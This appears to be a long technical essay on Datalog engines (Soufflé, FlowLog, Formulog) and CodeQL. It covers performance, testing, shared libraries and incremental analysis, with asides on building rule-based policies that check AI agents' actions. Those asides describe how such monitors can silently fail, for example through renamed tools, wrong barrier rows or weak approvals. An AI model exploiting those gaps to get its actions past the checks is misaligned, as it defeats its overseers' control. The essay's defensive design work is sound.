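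*Optimal On The Fly Index Selection in Polynomial Time* (Jordan, Scholz and Subotić, 2017) starts with a rule that uses one three-column table five times. The first use reads the whole table, and the other four search it on {x}, {x, y}, {x, z} and {x, y, z}. The method covers all four searches with two indexes, one sorted by x, y, z and one by x, z, instead of building an index for each search. Trying every possible set of indexes would not be feasible for wider tables, because a five-column table has 325 possible sort orders and any combination of them could be the best set.

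Using fewer indexes saves memory and time because the engine must insert each new row into every index on its table. The method assumes that every search should have an index and that the join order is already fixed. The second assumption is more limiting because changing the join order changes the searches.

### Join order

Jordan and colleagues leave the join order to the programmer, who usually has to annotate only a few rules. Abeysinghe and colleagues note that Soufflé has since gained an optimiser for join orders, but a bad order can still hurt performance badly. The best recent measurements of this effect come from another engine, FlowLog, which accepts rules in Soufflé's style.

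In *FlowLog*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) deliberately chose a bad join order for Doop's rule for statements that read a field, which joins `Load`, `PointsTo` and `FieldPointsTo`. A good order starts from `Load`, which lists those statements. The bad order joins the other two tables first, so it lists the contents of every field of every object that any variable may refer to, and only then checks whether the program reads that field through that variable. This join took in 8.4 million rows and produced 403 million, most of them useless. Restoring the good order cut the running time from 6.5 seconds to 2.2 on the web server Tomcat, and from 220 seconds to 9.8 on another program, fop.

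A database normally picks a join order from statistics about its tables. This is difficult with recursive rules, because the recursive tables start almost empty and the number of new rows changes every round. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in the first paper on *FlowLog*, therefore try to avoid the worst order instead of searching for the best. Their planner bases the order on how the tables in a rule connect, and the engine removes rows that have no match in the other tables before joining them. They tested three join orders for one Doop rule. The analysis took 12, 347 and 17 seconds without these two protections, and 15, 21 and 21 seconds with them.

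This seems like a good trade for agent policies, since an agent has to wait for the slowest rule. However, short test runs may not reveal a bad join order, because a join that considers every pair of events produces 400 pairs on a run with 20 events and 4 million on a run with 2,000.

### Data structures and threads

Soufflé stores tables in three main kinds of data structure. The usual one is a B-tree, a sorted tree with many rows in each node, which suits the searches described above. The second, a brie, is a form of trie, a tree that stores the common beginnings of rows only once, which saves space when many rows start with the same values. The third is for equivalence relations, in which any two members of a group are related to each other. A group of 1,000 members contains a million pairs, but Soufflé only has to store which group each member belongs to.

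The generated program keeps its tables in memory and stores nothing on disk between runs. This makes it faster than a conventional database, but it has to load its input each time. Zhao and colleagues found that on a points-to analysis with 1.2 gigabytes of input, Soufflé spent 54 of its 70 seconds loading, because it inserts rows into the indexes one at a time on a single thread.

Once the data is loaded, Soufflé uses several processor cores by splitting the outermost loop of each rule between threads. This works well when a round has thousands of new facts. If a round has only three, at most three threads have work, and all threads must wait for the round to end before starting the next. Program analyses often have many small rounds. Polonius, a set of rules that checks how Rust programs use memory, needed 1,487 rounds, and Soufflé took 202 seconds with 4 threads and 338 seconds with 64.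 The rounds in an agent policy are likely to be even smaller, since each new event adds only a few facts.

### The 2016 measurements

In 2016 Scholz and two other developers of Soufflé tested it on version 7 of OpenJDK, the standard Java library and tools. The input had 1.4 million variables, 350,000 objects, 160,000 methods and 590,000 method calls. They ran three analyses, each a few thousand lines of rules, on a machine with eight cores, and stopped any that took longer than 18 hours. They compared Soufflé with bddbddb, µZ (the Datalog engine inside the Z3 solver) and a Datalog engine built on the SQLite database.

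| Engine | Points-to, without contexts | Points-to, with contexts | Security analysis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| bddbddb | 30 min, 5.7 GB | did not finish | did not finish |
| SQLite-based engine | 6 h 20 min, 40.2 GB | did not finish | did not finish |
| µZ | did not finish | did not finish | did not finish |
| Soufflé | 35 s, 8.5 GB | 6 h 44 min, 206.4 GB | 14 h 45 min, 75.3 GB |

On the simplest analysis, Soufflé was about 51 times as fast as bddbddb. Its eight cores could explain at most an eightfold speedup, so at least a sixfold advantage must have come from something else. Soufflé and a hand-written tool for the same analysis both took just under a minute. This comparison mattered more at the time because it suggested that rules no longer had to be slower than ordinary code. But the simple analysis did not work out the call graph as it ran, which Doop does. The two harder analyses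 took most of a working day or longer, and one needed over 200 gigabytes of memory.

### Newer engines

These figures are now ten years old, and several engines have since beaten Soufflé, each by changing a different part of the design.

Flan (2024) specialises its generated code further than Soufflé does. Abeysinghe and colleagues point out that Soufflé generates C++ by joining prewritten pieces of text, one for each operation. This leaves general-purpose data structure code in the program, which the C++ compiler can't always remove. Flan also generates the code inside the indexes, which in their experiments could make an index ten times faster than a general one from a library. Overall, Flan was 1.4 to 12.5 times as fast as established engines. It is embedded in the programming language Scala, so developers can write rules and ordinary code together. With Soufflé, any computation that the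 rules can't express has to happen in another language, and the two sides have to exchange data in a common format.

Formulog's rules can call an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold at once. The solver can often run faster if each query builds on the last. Semi-naive evaluation derives everything that needs one step, then everything that needs two, and so on, which mixes unrelated queries together. *Making Formulog Fast* (Bembenek, Greenberg and Chong, 2024) replaces these rounds with eager evaluation, which immediately follows up the consequences of the latest fact. Eager evaluation may derive some facts more often than necessary, but its queries are more likely to build on one another.

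Bembenek and colleagues first translated Formulog's rules to unmodified Soufflé, where they ran 2.2 times as fast on average as in Formulog's own interpreter. Then they added eager evaluation to the interpreter in about 200 lines of code. On analyses that rely heavily on the solver, the interpreter was then 5.2 times as fast on average as the C++ code from Soufflé. The median speedup was only 1.2 times, so a few very large gains pulled up the average, and some analyses became slower. Bembenek and colleagues suggest that evaluation order might also matter for rules that call a chatbot, which may give better answers if successive prompts form a coherent conversation. They did not test this, but it could be relevant to a policy that asks a language model to classify text.

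FlowLog builds on Differential Dataflow, a library that processes changes to tables. Zhao and colleagues tested it against Soufflé and four other systems on 41 combinations of program and data. FlowLog was the fastest on 21 of them with 4 threads and on 36 with 64 threads. On a version of Doop with 136 rules, FlowLog analysed the program batik in 65 seconds with 4 threads, while Soufflé took 651. Soufflé was faster in some cases, including a set of rules for reconstructing assembly code from an executable, where it took 27 seconds with 4 threads and FlowLog took 88.

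The Doop figures probably overstate the gap to a well-tuned Soufflé, because Zhao and colleagues reported the median of up to five join orders for each case, whereas someone who maintains Soufflé rules would look for the fastest. FlowLog also used two to three times as much memory. In the 2026 comparison by Yu and colleagues, FlowLog was the fastest on all 24 benchmarks. With 32 threads, its median speedup over Soufflé was 3.9 times on Doop and 5.9 times on Polonius.

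The 2025 version of FlowLog was an interpreter, as was the version of Formulog that beat Soufflé's C++ code. Compilation is therefore only one source of speed, and a good evaluation order or the reuse of indexes between rules can matter more.

### Compiled or interpreted

Every change to the rules requires recompiling the C++. Zhao and colleagues measured compile times of about 10 seconds for small programs and 30 for larger ones such as their version of Doop. Hu and colleagues report about two minutes for a tool that checks Amazon's cloud networks. Recompiling also requires a C++ compiler, which some cloud services that run short pieces of code can't run.

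Soufflé can therefore also interpret the relational program directly. This is difficult because the fast data structures are C++ templates, which need their parameters at compile time, and there are too many combinations of column orders and types to prepare them all. Hu and colleagues reduced the number of combinations by having the interpreter rearrange the columns of each row before storing it, so every index can use the same sort order, and store every value as an integer. The remaining versions differ only in the kind of data structure and the number of columns, up to 16, so the developers could compile them all in advance.

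They compared the two modes on three sets of benchmarks:

| Rules | Interpreter's time relative to compiled code | First-run advantage of the interpreter, counting compilation (average) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doop | 1.6 to 2.2× | 2.1× |
| Amazon network checks | 1.4 to 1.8× | 0.8× |
| Disassembler | 1.3 to 5.7×, with one outlier at 23× | 15.2× |

A value below 1 in the last column means that compiling was faster even for a single run. The network checks took up to 35 minutes, so two minutes of compilation were worthwhile. Soufflé's previous interpreter, which read the sort order from memory for every comparison, was up to 12 times slower than compiled code on Doop and up to 43 times slower on the disassembler.

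Most of the remaining gap comes from a few rules. In one benchmark, four rules accounted for nearly 73% of it. The worst one tested an arithmetic condition 544 million times, and each test took the interpreter 14 steps. When Hu and colleagues combined those steps into a single instruction by hand, the rule's time fell from 44 seconds to 4. Interpretation therefore most slows rules that do arithmetic on a very large number of candidate rows.

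Whether to compile or interpret an agent policy depends mainly on how many decisions it makes between edits. Suppose compilation takes 30 seconds, and a decision takes 1 millisecond with compiled rules and 2 with interpreted ones. Compilation then saves time overall only after 30,000 decisions. A service that checks 1,000 actions a second reaches that number in half a minute, so it should use compiled rules even if they change every week. A team whose agents propose 500 actions a day would need two months, and weekly edits would have replaced the rules eight times by then. That team can use the interpreter and put each change into effect at once. People who are still writing and testing rules will also usually prefer the interpreter.

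The outlier in the table is the shortest run, in which the compiled program took 0.02 seconds and the interpreter took 0.46. Hu and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the preparation the interpreter does before it starts. A monitor that launched a new interpreter for every proposed action would repeat that preparation each time, so it should keep one running or use compiled code.

### Wrong answers from the engine

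A correct policy can still give a wrong decision if the engine has a bug. Query bugs, where the engine finishes normally but leaves out some facts or adds false ones, are more dangerous than crashes, which are at least visible. Testers have trouble finding query bugs because they usually don't know the right answer. They could compare the results of running the same rules on several engines, but this is difficult because almost every engine has its own dialect.

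Mansur, Christakis and Wüstholz (2021), in *Metamorphic Testing of Datalog Engines*, get around this by comparing an engine with itself. Their tool, queryFuzz, generates a random program or extends an existing one, then changes a rule in a way whose effect it can predict. For example, these two rules must give the same result:

```
Influences(x, y) :- DependsOn(y, x).
Influences(x, y) :- DependsOn(y, x), DependsOn(y, w).
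```

The added condition requires y to depend on some event w, which always holds because y depends on x. If the results differ, the engine has a bug, even if nobody knows which result is correct. Other changes can only shrink the result or only enlarge it. For example, if the tool replaces `DependsOn(y, x)` with `DependsOn(x, x)` in a rule that derives `Influences(x, x)`, the new rule can find only events that depend on themselves.

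The prediction relies on a theorem from database theory. For two rules without recursion or negation, every result of rule B is also a result of rule A if and only if renaming A's variables can turn its head into B's head and each condition in its body into one of B's conditions. In the example, renaming w to x turns the longer rule into the shorter one, and the shorter rule is already part of the longer one, so the two rules always give the same results. A separate transformation tests negation by replacing a condition with the negation of its opposite. The result should stay the same, but the engine has to evaluate an extra layer of rules.

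The tool found 13 previously unknown query bugs: eight in Soufflé, four in µZ and one in DDlog, another engine, which is built on Differential Dataflow. The developers confirmed all of them and had fixed six by the time of the paper. Between May 2020, when the testing began, and February 2021, everyone else reported only three query bugs in these engines, which suggests that people who just use an engine rarely notice such bugs. Mansur and colleagues tested Soufflé for longer than the other engines, so its higher count doesn't show that it is less reliable.

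Five of Soufflé's eight query bugs were in the stage that optimises the rules before translating them. In one, the step that removes redundant conditions mishandled one-column tables, and the program returned 240 rows instead of 306. Another was in the optimisation that restricts the computation to what a query needs, and it gave a wrong result when a rule contained negation. Two of the eight were in the brie data structure, and one of them had been there for at least a year and a half. The DDlog bug was an integer overflow. That engine counts how many times it has derived each fact, and when the count became too large for a 32-bit integer, the result came out empty.

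For a policy, 66 missing rows in a table of denials would mean 66 actions that go ahead without any error message. The same test would work on the policy's own rules. A maintainer could rewrite a rule in a way that should make no difference, run both versions over recorded agent runs, and list any denial that only one of them produces. Mansur and colleagues do the comparison with two Datalog rules, which is much faster than exporting large results:

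```
OnlyOld(a) :- DenyOld(a), !DenyNew(a).
OnlyNew(a) :- DenyNew(a), !DenyOld(a).
```

The interpreter is also faster for testing. queryFuzz changes the rules for every test, and a test took 0.08 seconds with Soufflé's interpreter and 12 seconds with compilation. A policy that runs as compiled code still needs some tests in that mode, because the two modes execute different code.

Later tools generate more varied programs. *Dependency-Aware Metamorphic Testing of Datalog Engines* (2023) takes into account how the rules depend on one another. *E Graph Based Metamorphic Testing for Datalog Engines* (2026) uses an e-graph, a data structure that stores many equivalent versions of an expression. The tool rewrites a program in ways that preserve its meaning, extracts several versions and checks that the engine gives the same result for all of them. It reproduced the older query bugs within its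 scope and found a new one in FlowLog.

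## CodeQL: shared libraries behind thousands of queries

CodeQL contains hundreds of queries for about a dozen programming languages, and most of them rely on shared libraries. Its developers therefore needed a way to divide a large body of rules into parts that other people can reuse, which Scholz found missing in plain Datalog.

In March 2016 Semmle offered about 2,500 analyses for eight languages (Avgustinov, de Moor and colleagues, *QL*, 2016). These included checks for ordinary bugs, while GitHub's recent counts cover only security. *CodeQL 2.26.1 (2026-07-15)* (GitHub, 2026) reports 628 security queries, of which 497 run by default. The total was 626 seven months earlier (GitHub, *CodeQL 2.23.7 (2025-12-05)*, 2025). GitHub's release notes from the months in between list dozens of library changes, so most of the maintenance work seems to go into the code that queries share.

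### Classes and method calls as Datalog

QL looks like an object-oriented language such as Java, but its classes are only logical properties of existing values, and it never creates objects. A subclass is an implication: whatever has the narrower property also has the wider one. Here is a class with one subclass, slightly simplified, and a query that uses them:

```
class Call extends @call {
  string risk() { result = "low" }
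}
class ShellCall extends Call {
  ShellCall() { callsName(this, "system") }
  string risk() { result = "high" }
}

from Call c
select c, c.risk()
```

The database supplies `@call`, which lists every call in a program, and `callsName`, which pairs each call with the name of the function it calls. The line `ShellCall() { ... }` resembles a Java constructor but only states the condition for membership. A shell call is a call to `system`, a function that runs operating system commands. In Datalog, the classes and the query become:

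```
Call(c)         :- DbCall(c).
ShellCall(c)    :- Call(c), CallsName(c, "system").

Risk(c, "high") :- ShellCall(c).
Risk(c, "low")  :- Call(c), !ShellCall(c).

Answer(c, r)    :- Call(c), Risk(c, r).
```

If a program calls `print`, `system` and `open`, the answer is low for `print`, high for `system` and low for `open`. The method becomes a table, and the negation selects its most specific version, so a call gets the general answer only if it is not in the subclass.

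The rule for `ShellCall` has to start from `Call(c)`, because if it started from `ShellCall(c)`, the engine would need an existing `ShellCall` fact to derive the first one, and the table would stay empty. To avoid this, Avgustinov and colleagues translate each class into three tables. The first holds the values that belong to all the parent classes, the second holds those that also meet the class's own condition, and the third holds the final members. The second and third differ only for an abstract class, whose members are all the members of its subclasses.

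Classes can overlap, because any condition can define one. In an example from Avgustinov and colleagues, a subclass of digits contains the even primes and has a method that returns "even prime", so a query for the even digits and their kinds returns that answer for 2. If they add another subclass of digits, `Two`, whose version of the method returns "two", the same query gives both answers for 2, because neither subclass is more specific than the other. They considered forbidding such overlaps, but no procedure can decide in general whether two classes overlap. They also found overlaps useful. For example, a data flow library can describe several kinds of flow in separate classes and combine them.

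In a policy for agents, overlaps would need more care. Suppose one class covers email tools and gives the verdict "ask a person", while another covers internal tools and gives "allow". An internal email tool would get both verdicts, so the policy would need another rule to decide which one applies. A new subclass of email tools with the verdict "allow" would replace "ask a person" for its members, even if nobody edited the original rule.

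QL also treats declared types as conditions. If a predicate (QL's word for a relation that rules define) expects a `ShellCall` and a query passes it values of the broader type `Call`, QL keeps only the shell calls and reports no error. This makes queries short, but a mistake can produce an empty table instead of an error. The compiler infers types for the generated Datalog and reports many formulas that can never hold, though no tool can find all of them. A denial rule whose conditions can never hold would block nothing, so a policy compiler should probably have the same check.

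### Computing only what a query needs

GitHub's *Evaluation of QL programs* explains that the CodeQL engine translates a QL program into Datalog, optimises it and evaluates it from the bottom up. GitHub's *Troubleshooting query performance* adds that every predicate and class becomes a table, and that large tables take a lot of computation. This is a problem for libraries, because their writers can't know which code a future query will need and so write predicates about all the code in a program.

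Suppose a library defines which functions may write to disk, directly or through other functions, and a query needs this only for the functions that handle web requests:

```
Writes(f) :- WritesDirectly(f).
Writes(f) :- Calls(f, g), Writes(g).

Answer(f) :- Handler(f), Writes(f).
```

Bottom-up evaluation would fill `Writes` for the whole program and then discard most of it. The magic-sets method adds a table of the functions that the answer can depend on:

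```
Needed(f) :- Handler(f).
Needed(g) :- Needed(f), Calls(f, g).

Writes(f) :- Needed(f), WritesDirectly(f).
Writes(f) :- Needed(f), Calls(f, g), Writes(g).

Answer(f) :- Handler(f), Writes(f).
```

The answers are the same, but if the handlers can reach 3,000 of a program's 200,000 functions, `Writes` now has at most 3,000 rows. *Magic Sets and Other Strange Ways to Implement Logic Programs* (Bancilhon, Maier and colleagues, 1986) describes the method, which was designed so that the engine could still evaluate bottom-up and use efficient methods for very large joins.

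A library author can't make this change by hand, because each query needs a different part of the table. CodeQL's optimiser makes it separately for each query. Without it, a ten-line query could force the engine to compute every library table it depends on for the whole program. When a query concerns every function, the method saves nothing and adds the work of computing `Needed`.

The translation of method calls also creates unnecessary work. Each call becomes a choice between all the classes that define the method, and a widely used class can have a great many subclasses. If the query above started with `from ShellCall c`, the "low" case could never apply. The optimiser detects such contradictions and drops the impossible cases. It also removes type checks that other conditions already imply and copies short rules into the places that use them. What remains is:

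```
Answer(c, "high") :- DbCall(c), CallsName(c, "system").
```

An early version of the compiler produced SQL for an ordinary database system. Avgustinov and colleagues found its performance disappointing, because QL queries turn into deeply nested joins with a lot of recursion, which most SQL systems handle badly. Semmle therefore built its own engine.

### From source code to a short query

A CodeQL analysis starts with an extractor, a separate program for each language that reads source code and fills a database. Semmle based its extractors on existing compilers. A schema lists the tables of the database and the type of each column. Avgustinov and colleagues show how the JavaScript comparison `x === 1` might look in a simplified table of expressions:

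```
exprs(1, 1, 0, 0).    // x: a variable, first child of expression 0
exprs(2, 0, 0, 1).    // 1: a number, second child of expression 0
```

The columns hold the expression's identifier, its kind, its parent and its position under the parent. A query that used this table directly would depend on the column order and the codes for each kind. The libraries instead define a class `Expr` with methods such as `getParent`, and subclasses for each kind of expression. If the developers move the parents to a separate table, they rewrite the two methods that use the parent column, and every query keeps working. A similar layer of classes or rules could protect an agent policy from changes in log format.

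The next layer describes how a program runs. A control flow graph shows which steps can follow each step. Static single assignment form, or SSA, gives each assignment its own version of the variable, so an analysis can tell which assignment a later use refers to. If one branch sets `x` to 1 and another sets it to 2, the code after the branches needs a third version that merges the two.

That merged version doesn't exist in the source code, and plain Datalog can't create new values. The extractor could create them, but Schäfer, Avgustinov and de Moor (2017), in *Algebraic Data Types for Object-oriented Datalog*, argue against this because it would make the extractor depend on the analysis. A change to how the analysis builds the graph might then also change how the extractor builds databases. They extended QL so that rules can create structured values, such as a pair of a program point and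 a variable. A programmer can add a condition that limits which of these values exist, because otherwise a recursive type could generate them forever.

Above these layers, the libraries track data through assignments, fields and calls, and describe what particular web frameworks and database packages do. A query can then be very short. This one finds SQL injection in Java, where text from an outside user can change the meaning of a database command. It leaves out the import lines:

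```
module Config implements DataFlow::ConfigSig {
  predicate isSource(DataFlow::Node n)  { n instanceof RemoteFlowSource }
  predicate isSink(DataFlow::Node n)    { n instanceof QueryInjectionSink }
  predicate isBarrier(DataFlow::Node n) { n instanceof SimpleTypeSanitizer }
}
module Flow = TaintTracking::Global<Config>;

from DataFlow::Node source, DataFlow::Node sink
where Flow::flow(source, sink)
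select sink, "This database command depends on outside data."
```

The barrier covers values such as numbers, which can't carry malicious text. `TaintTracking::Global` is a parameterised module, which GitHub's *QL language specification* defines as a library module that takes types, predicates or other modules as arguments. `ConfigSig` lists the predicates that the library expects, and `<Config>` supplies the query's own versions. The recursive taint rules are in the library, so each query gets its own copy without its author having to write them.

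The query relies on at least eight pieces of shared work:

| What the analysis needs | What supplies it |
| --- | --- |
| Which expressions hold data from outside users | `RemoteFlowSource` and models of web frameworks |
| Which arguments become database commands | `QueryInjectionSink` and models of database packages |
| Which values are harmless because of their type | `SimpleTypeSanitizer` |
| How data moves through assignments, fields and calls | data flow library |
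| Which method a call may run | call graph library |
| Which assignment a variable's value comes from | control flow and SSA libraries |
| What functions without available source code do to data | models of those functions |
| The program's expressions, types and names | extractor and syntax classes |

The author names four of the eight libraries, including the one for data flow, and gets the other four without naming them. An error in any of the eight can also make a correct query return a wrong result.

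To measure how much code the libraries save, Avgustinov and colleagues rewrote in QL the checks from Error Prone, a tool that finds common mistakes in Java programs. An experienced QL programmer took about a month to get all 101 checks to pass the original tests. The Java checks had about 9,400 lines, excluding the code that suggests fixes, and the QL checks had just under 2,000. Neither figure includes the underlying libraries. Without import lines and other boilerplate, the Java version was still 3.5 times as long.

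The QL version was about four times slower. On Apache Hadoop, which has 1.5 million lines of code, 97 checks took 201 seconds in QL and 46 in Error Prone. Error Prone examines one file at a time during compilation, while CodeQL queries a database of the whole program. Avgustinov and colleagues consider several minutes acceptable for an analysis that runs separately from compilation, but checking an agent's policy before each action can't take that long.

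Someone has to build all these layers before the first short query for a language can run. For code that CodeQL doesn't cover, including PHP, shell scripts and Terraform, GitHub now offers an AI scanner. According to GitHub's *AI Scan for pull requests generally available* (2026), the scanner's findings appear next to CodeQL's alerts on a proposed change, with an "AI" label, but can't block the change.

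### Library functions as rows

Most programs call functions whose source code isn't in the database. CodeQL needs a model of each such function, which states whether it is a source or a sink, or how data passes through it. Developers can write these models in QL, but many are so similar that a table is enough. With some columns left out, and in Datalog's notation, four rows might be:

```
SinkModel("java.sql", "Statement", "execute", "argument 0", "sql-injection").
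SummaryModel("java.lang", "String", "concat", "argument 0", "return value").
BarrierModel("com.shop", "Clean", "escapeHtml", "return value", "html-injection").
BarrierGuardModel("com.shop", "Paths", "isSafe", "argument 0", "true", "path-injection").
```

The summary row means that tainted text passed to `concat` makes the result tainted. A single rule can turn every sink row into sinks:

```
Sink(arg, kind) :- SinkModel(pkg, class, method, n, kind),
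                   CallTo(call, pkg, class, method),
                   Argument(call, n, arg).
```

Supporting another database package then takes more rows but no new rules. GitHub calls this approach "models as data". Users write the rows in YAML, a plain text format, and can publish them in a model pack for other projects to use. A policy for an agent with 300 tools could work the same way, with one row for each tool and a few rules that apply to all of them.

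Until April 2026, users had to write QL to add a barrier. GitHub's *CodeQL now supports sanitizers and validators in models-as-data* (2026) announced two new kinds of row for eight languages and language pairs, including C/C++ and Rust. A barrier row marks a function whose output is safe, such as one that escapes special characters. A barrier guard row marks a function that checks data and returns true or false, and the taint stops on the branch where the check gave the expected result. Each row applies to one kind of vulnerability, so a row that marks a function's output as safe for a web page doesn't mark it as safe for a database command.

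A wrong barrier row is more dangerous than a wrong source row because it hides real problems in every query that uses it, whereas an extra source produces extra alerts, which somebody will probably notice. GitHub's own library wrongly treated the result of the Java method `File.getName()`, which returns the last part of a file path, as safe for building another path. For the path `uploads/..`, the method returns `..`, which refers to the folder above. GitHub's *CodeQL 2.26.2 adds Swift 6.3.3 and Kotlin 2.4.10 support* (2026) announced that the method no longer counts as a complete barrier and warned of more results. In an agent policy, a row stating that a tool's output is always clean could let through every later action that depends on that output. Reviewers should check such rows at least as carefully as the rules.

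Language models now write some of the rows, including source and sink models for Apache POI, a Java library for Office documents, which were added in version 2.26.1. Tools already generated other models automatically, and a "neutral" row can limit where those apply. GitHub's *CodeQL 2.24.3 adds Java 26 support and other improvements* (2026) announced support for neutral rows in Rust.

Rows can't replace QL entirely. Version 2.26.1 also stopped accepting variables as sources and sinks in C and C++ rows, and GitHub told users to rewrite those models in QL.

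### Tests, versions and old code

A CodeQL test consists of a small program, a query and a file of expected results. The test command builds a database from the program, runs the query and reports every difference from the file. In the web page example, line 5 writes a visitor's raw text and line 6 writes an escaped copy, so the expected file would list only line 5. If a library change broke the barrier for `escape`, line 6 would also appear in the results and the test would fail. The developer would then have to fix the library or change the expected file, and a reviewer would see the change. Without line 6, the test would still pass if the query flagged every line that writes to a page.

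Queries also have metadata, such as a name, a description and a rating of how often their alerts are correct. According to GitHub's *CodeQL query help*, each query in GitHub's main suites has a published help page that describes the problem and how to avoid it. In its *Query metadata style guide*, GitHub asks contributors to follow the same structure as the standard queries.

Contributed queries that aren't ready for general use go into an experimental part of the repository, where GitHub may change or remove them without the usual notice. GitHub's *CodeQL 2.26.0 (2026-07-08)* (2026) lists one new standard query and one new experimental query. The standard query finds user input that reaches an AI model's system prompt, which could let an attacker change the model's behaviour. The experimental query finds checks that reject private network addresses in their usual form but miss the same addresses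 in a newer format. GitHub's count of security queries rose by one, so it apparently leaves out the experimental query.

GitHub distributes queries and libraries in packs. Trent (2026), in *Must Learn CodeQL*, describes a pack as a versioned collection with a file that names the packs it depends on. His example accepts any version of the JavaScript library, but a team that wants the same results from one month to the next would fix the version and upgrade deliberately. A change in GitHub's repository shows that the file in an older version of the C++ pack also names the extractor and database schema, which ties the library's version to the kind of database it can read.

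A developer who changes a library adds a short change note with a category, such as "minor analysis improvement". According to one note in GitHub's repository, the C++ library now calculates more precise ranges for two functions that read characters from a file. The release process later moves these notes into the change log, where breaking changes and deprecated code have their own headings.

Deprecated code keeps working for a while, with a message naming its replacement, so users have time to update their queries. Version 2.26.0 removed about a dozen deprecated items from the C++ library, nearly all with a named replacement. A larger removal came in September 2024, when version 2.0.0 of one library pack deleted many old-style taint and data flow configurations (Smowton, 2024, *Merge pull request #17480 from github/post-release-prep/codeql-cli-2.19.0*). GitHub also removed a module that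 tried to recognise machines that users run themselves by their labels, because it concluded that labels don't reliably distinguish them from GitHub's own machines (GitHub, 2026).

If a developer deletes or renames a class, a custom query that uses it stops compiling, so its owner finds out immediately. A change of meaning is harder to notice. In version 2.26.0, the C# class `BinaryArithmeticOperation` began to include statements such as `a += b`. Custom queries that use it still compile but may return more rows. A few weeks earlier, GitHub's *CodeQL 2.25.4 (2026-05-05)* (2026) had announced a complete rewrite of the C# control flow graph, which changed the meaning of one method without renaming it. To see how such changes affect a custom query, its owner would have to test it against expected results or compare its results on real code between versions.

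A rewritten predicate can return the same rows much more slowly, so GitHub's developers also compare running times on real projects before they merge a library change.

### One library change, many queries

GitHub's *CodeQL documentation* lists 21 releases between September 2025 and July 2026, about one every two weeks. GitHub deploys each of them automatically to everyone who uses code scanning on its website. A library change can therefore alter the alerts of many queries across many projects at once, without anyone editing a query or the code under analysis. GitHub documents several such changes in 2026:

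| Version | Change to the shared library | Expected effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.24.2 | More ways of checking text against a pattern count as barriers | Fewer alerts from several Java queries |
| 2.24.3 | Models for Java packages starting with `javax` also cover `jakarta` | More alerts in code that uses `jakarta` |
| 2.26.0 | Python analysis follows values stored in an object's attributes | Possibly more results |
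| 2.26.0 | Python taint tracking is more precise for lists and other containers | Possibly fewer false positives |
| 2.26.4 | Some checks in GitHub Actions protect only against certain events | Possibly more alerts from every query that uses the shared class |

A CodeQL model can become outdated while the analysis still runs normally. When Java's enterprise packages moved from `javax` to `jakarta`, some of CodeQL's models still matched only the old name. Programs that had switched lost part of their coverage, and the only visible effect was fewer alerts. An agent policy could fail the same way if someone renamed `send_email` to `email_send`, because a rule that lists the old name would derive no denials for the new tool. A consistency rule that reports tools without labels would catch this.

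A shared change to the pattern checks needed more work later. In February, GitHub's *CodeQL adds Go 1.26 and Kotlin 2.3.10 support and improves query accuracy* (2026) announced that a Java annotation for patterns now counted as a barrier for three named queries, including the one for unsafe file paths. In July, the notes for version 2.26.1 announced the same change again for the file path query. The February change had probably not taken full effect there, although it had apparently worked for the other two. Testing a shared change on one query may therefore not show that it works in all of them.

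The class with the largest documented effect is `ControlCheck`, which is used in queries for GitHub Actions, a service that runs scripts in response to repository events such as pull requests (proposed code changes). If a script with access to secrets downloads and runs code from a stranger's pull request, the stranger can steal those secrets. Several queries look for this vulnerability, and they share `ControlCheck` to represent the checks that can make such a script safe.

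GitHub narrowed this class twice within a month. In August, it stopped treating checks based on a deployment environment, where a person may have to approve the run, as protection against code that changes between the check and its use. In September, GitHub (2026) stopped counting checks on who opened a pull request for events that don't contain that information. Both changes let the queries catch problems they had missed, and GitHub warned that the queries might produce more alerts.

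Approvals in an agent policy can have both weaknesses. The rule that denies a protected call without `HasApproval(a)` is safe only if the approval covers the exact arguments of the call and the agent can't change those arguments afterwards. If many rules share one definition of a valid approval, correcting that definition fixes them all. The correction may also block actions that were previously allowed, so the maintainers should first compare both versions on recorded agent runs, as with any rewritten rule.

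Such comparisons need a stable way to identify a result. In version 2.26.4, GitHub moved the reported locations of some Rust alerts to the actual source and sink. Some existing alerts closed and reappeared as new ones on different lines, although the code still had the same problems.

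## Updating results after a small code change

A full CodeQL scan takes as long after a one-line edit as after a rewrite. On a Go project of about 10,000 lines, one scan took around six minutes. GitHub Next's project page *Incremental CodeQL* notes that a developer who then corrected a typo in a comment would wait another six minutes for the same alerts. *Incrementalizing Production CodeQL Analyses* (Szabó, 2023) cites a survey in which nearly three quarters of developers would not consider an analyser that takes longer than a few minutes.

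An incremental analysis keeps its earlier results and updates only the parts that a change affects. The time saved depends on how far the effects of the change spread.

### Small edits with distant effects

In the web page example, `wrap` returns the text it receives. If a developer changes it to return a fixed text, the fact `DependsOn(c, s)` disappears, and so do `Tainted(c)`, `Tainted(write5)` and `Alert(write5)`. The line that loses its alert may be in a different file from `wrap`, and hundreds of other lines may call `wrap`. The techniques that make an analysis precise tend to spread the effects of a change. Following data through calls carries the effects into other functions, and one changed assignment changes a row in every context of its method if the analysis keeps separate facts for each calling context.

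Additions can also have distant effects. In an example from *Provenance Guided Rollback Suggestions* (2025), a developer adds one assignment and one field read to a program. The points-to analysis then derives that two variables, one holding a user's session, may refer to the same object.

Before Szabó's study, the evidence on typical edits was mixed. Szabó and others had changed single expressions and statements in Java programs, choosing edits that were likely to alter the result, but most had small effects. David Zhao and others deleted and restored up to 1,000 random facts in a points-to analysis adapted from Doop, and the effects varied widely. Their engine therefore recomputes from scratch when it predicts that a change will have a large effect. *Programming with High-Level Abstractions* (2024) describes a selective mechanism of this kind in Soufflé.

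### Why deletion is harder than addition

If a rule has no negation, an engine can handle an added fact by continuing semi-naive evaluation with that fact as the newest one. After a deletion, it has to find out which conclusions no longer hold. It could count the ways of deriving each fact and drop the fact when the count reaches zero, but recursion can defeat this. Suppose a loop copies `x` to `y` and `y` back to `x`, and `x` also receives a visitor's input:

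```
DependsOn(x, input).
DependsOn(y, x).
DependsOn(x, y).
```

If the developer removes the first line, neither variable can hold the visitor's text any more. But `x` is still marked as tainted because of `y`, and `y` because of `x`, so both counts stay at one.

Delete-and-rederive (DRed), a well-known method from 1993, avoids this error. It first deletes every conclusion that may depend on the removed fact, here the taint on both variables, and then restores those that the remaining facts still support. If `x` also received text from a second visitor, DRed would delete both taint facts and derive them again, so it can do a lot of work without changing the result. According to *Incremental Maintenance of DatalogMTL Materialisations* (2025), DRed needs semi-naive evaluation in both stages to be efficient.

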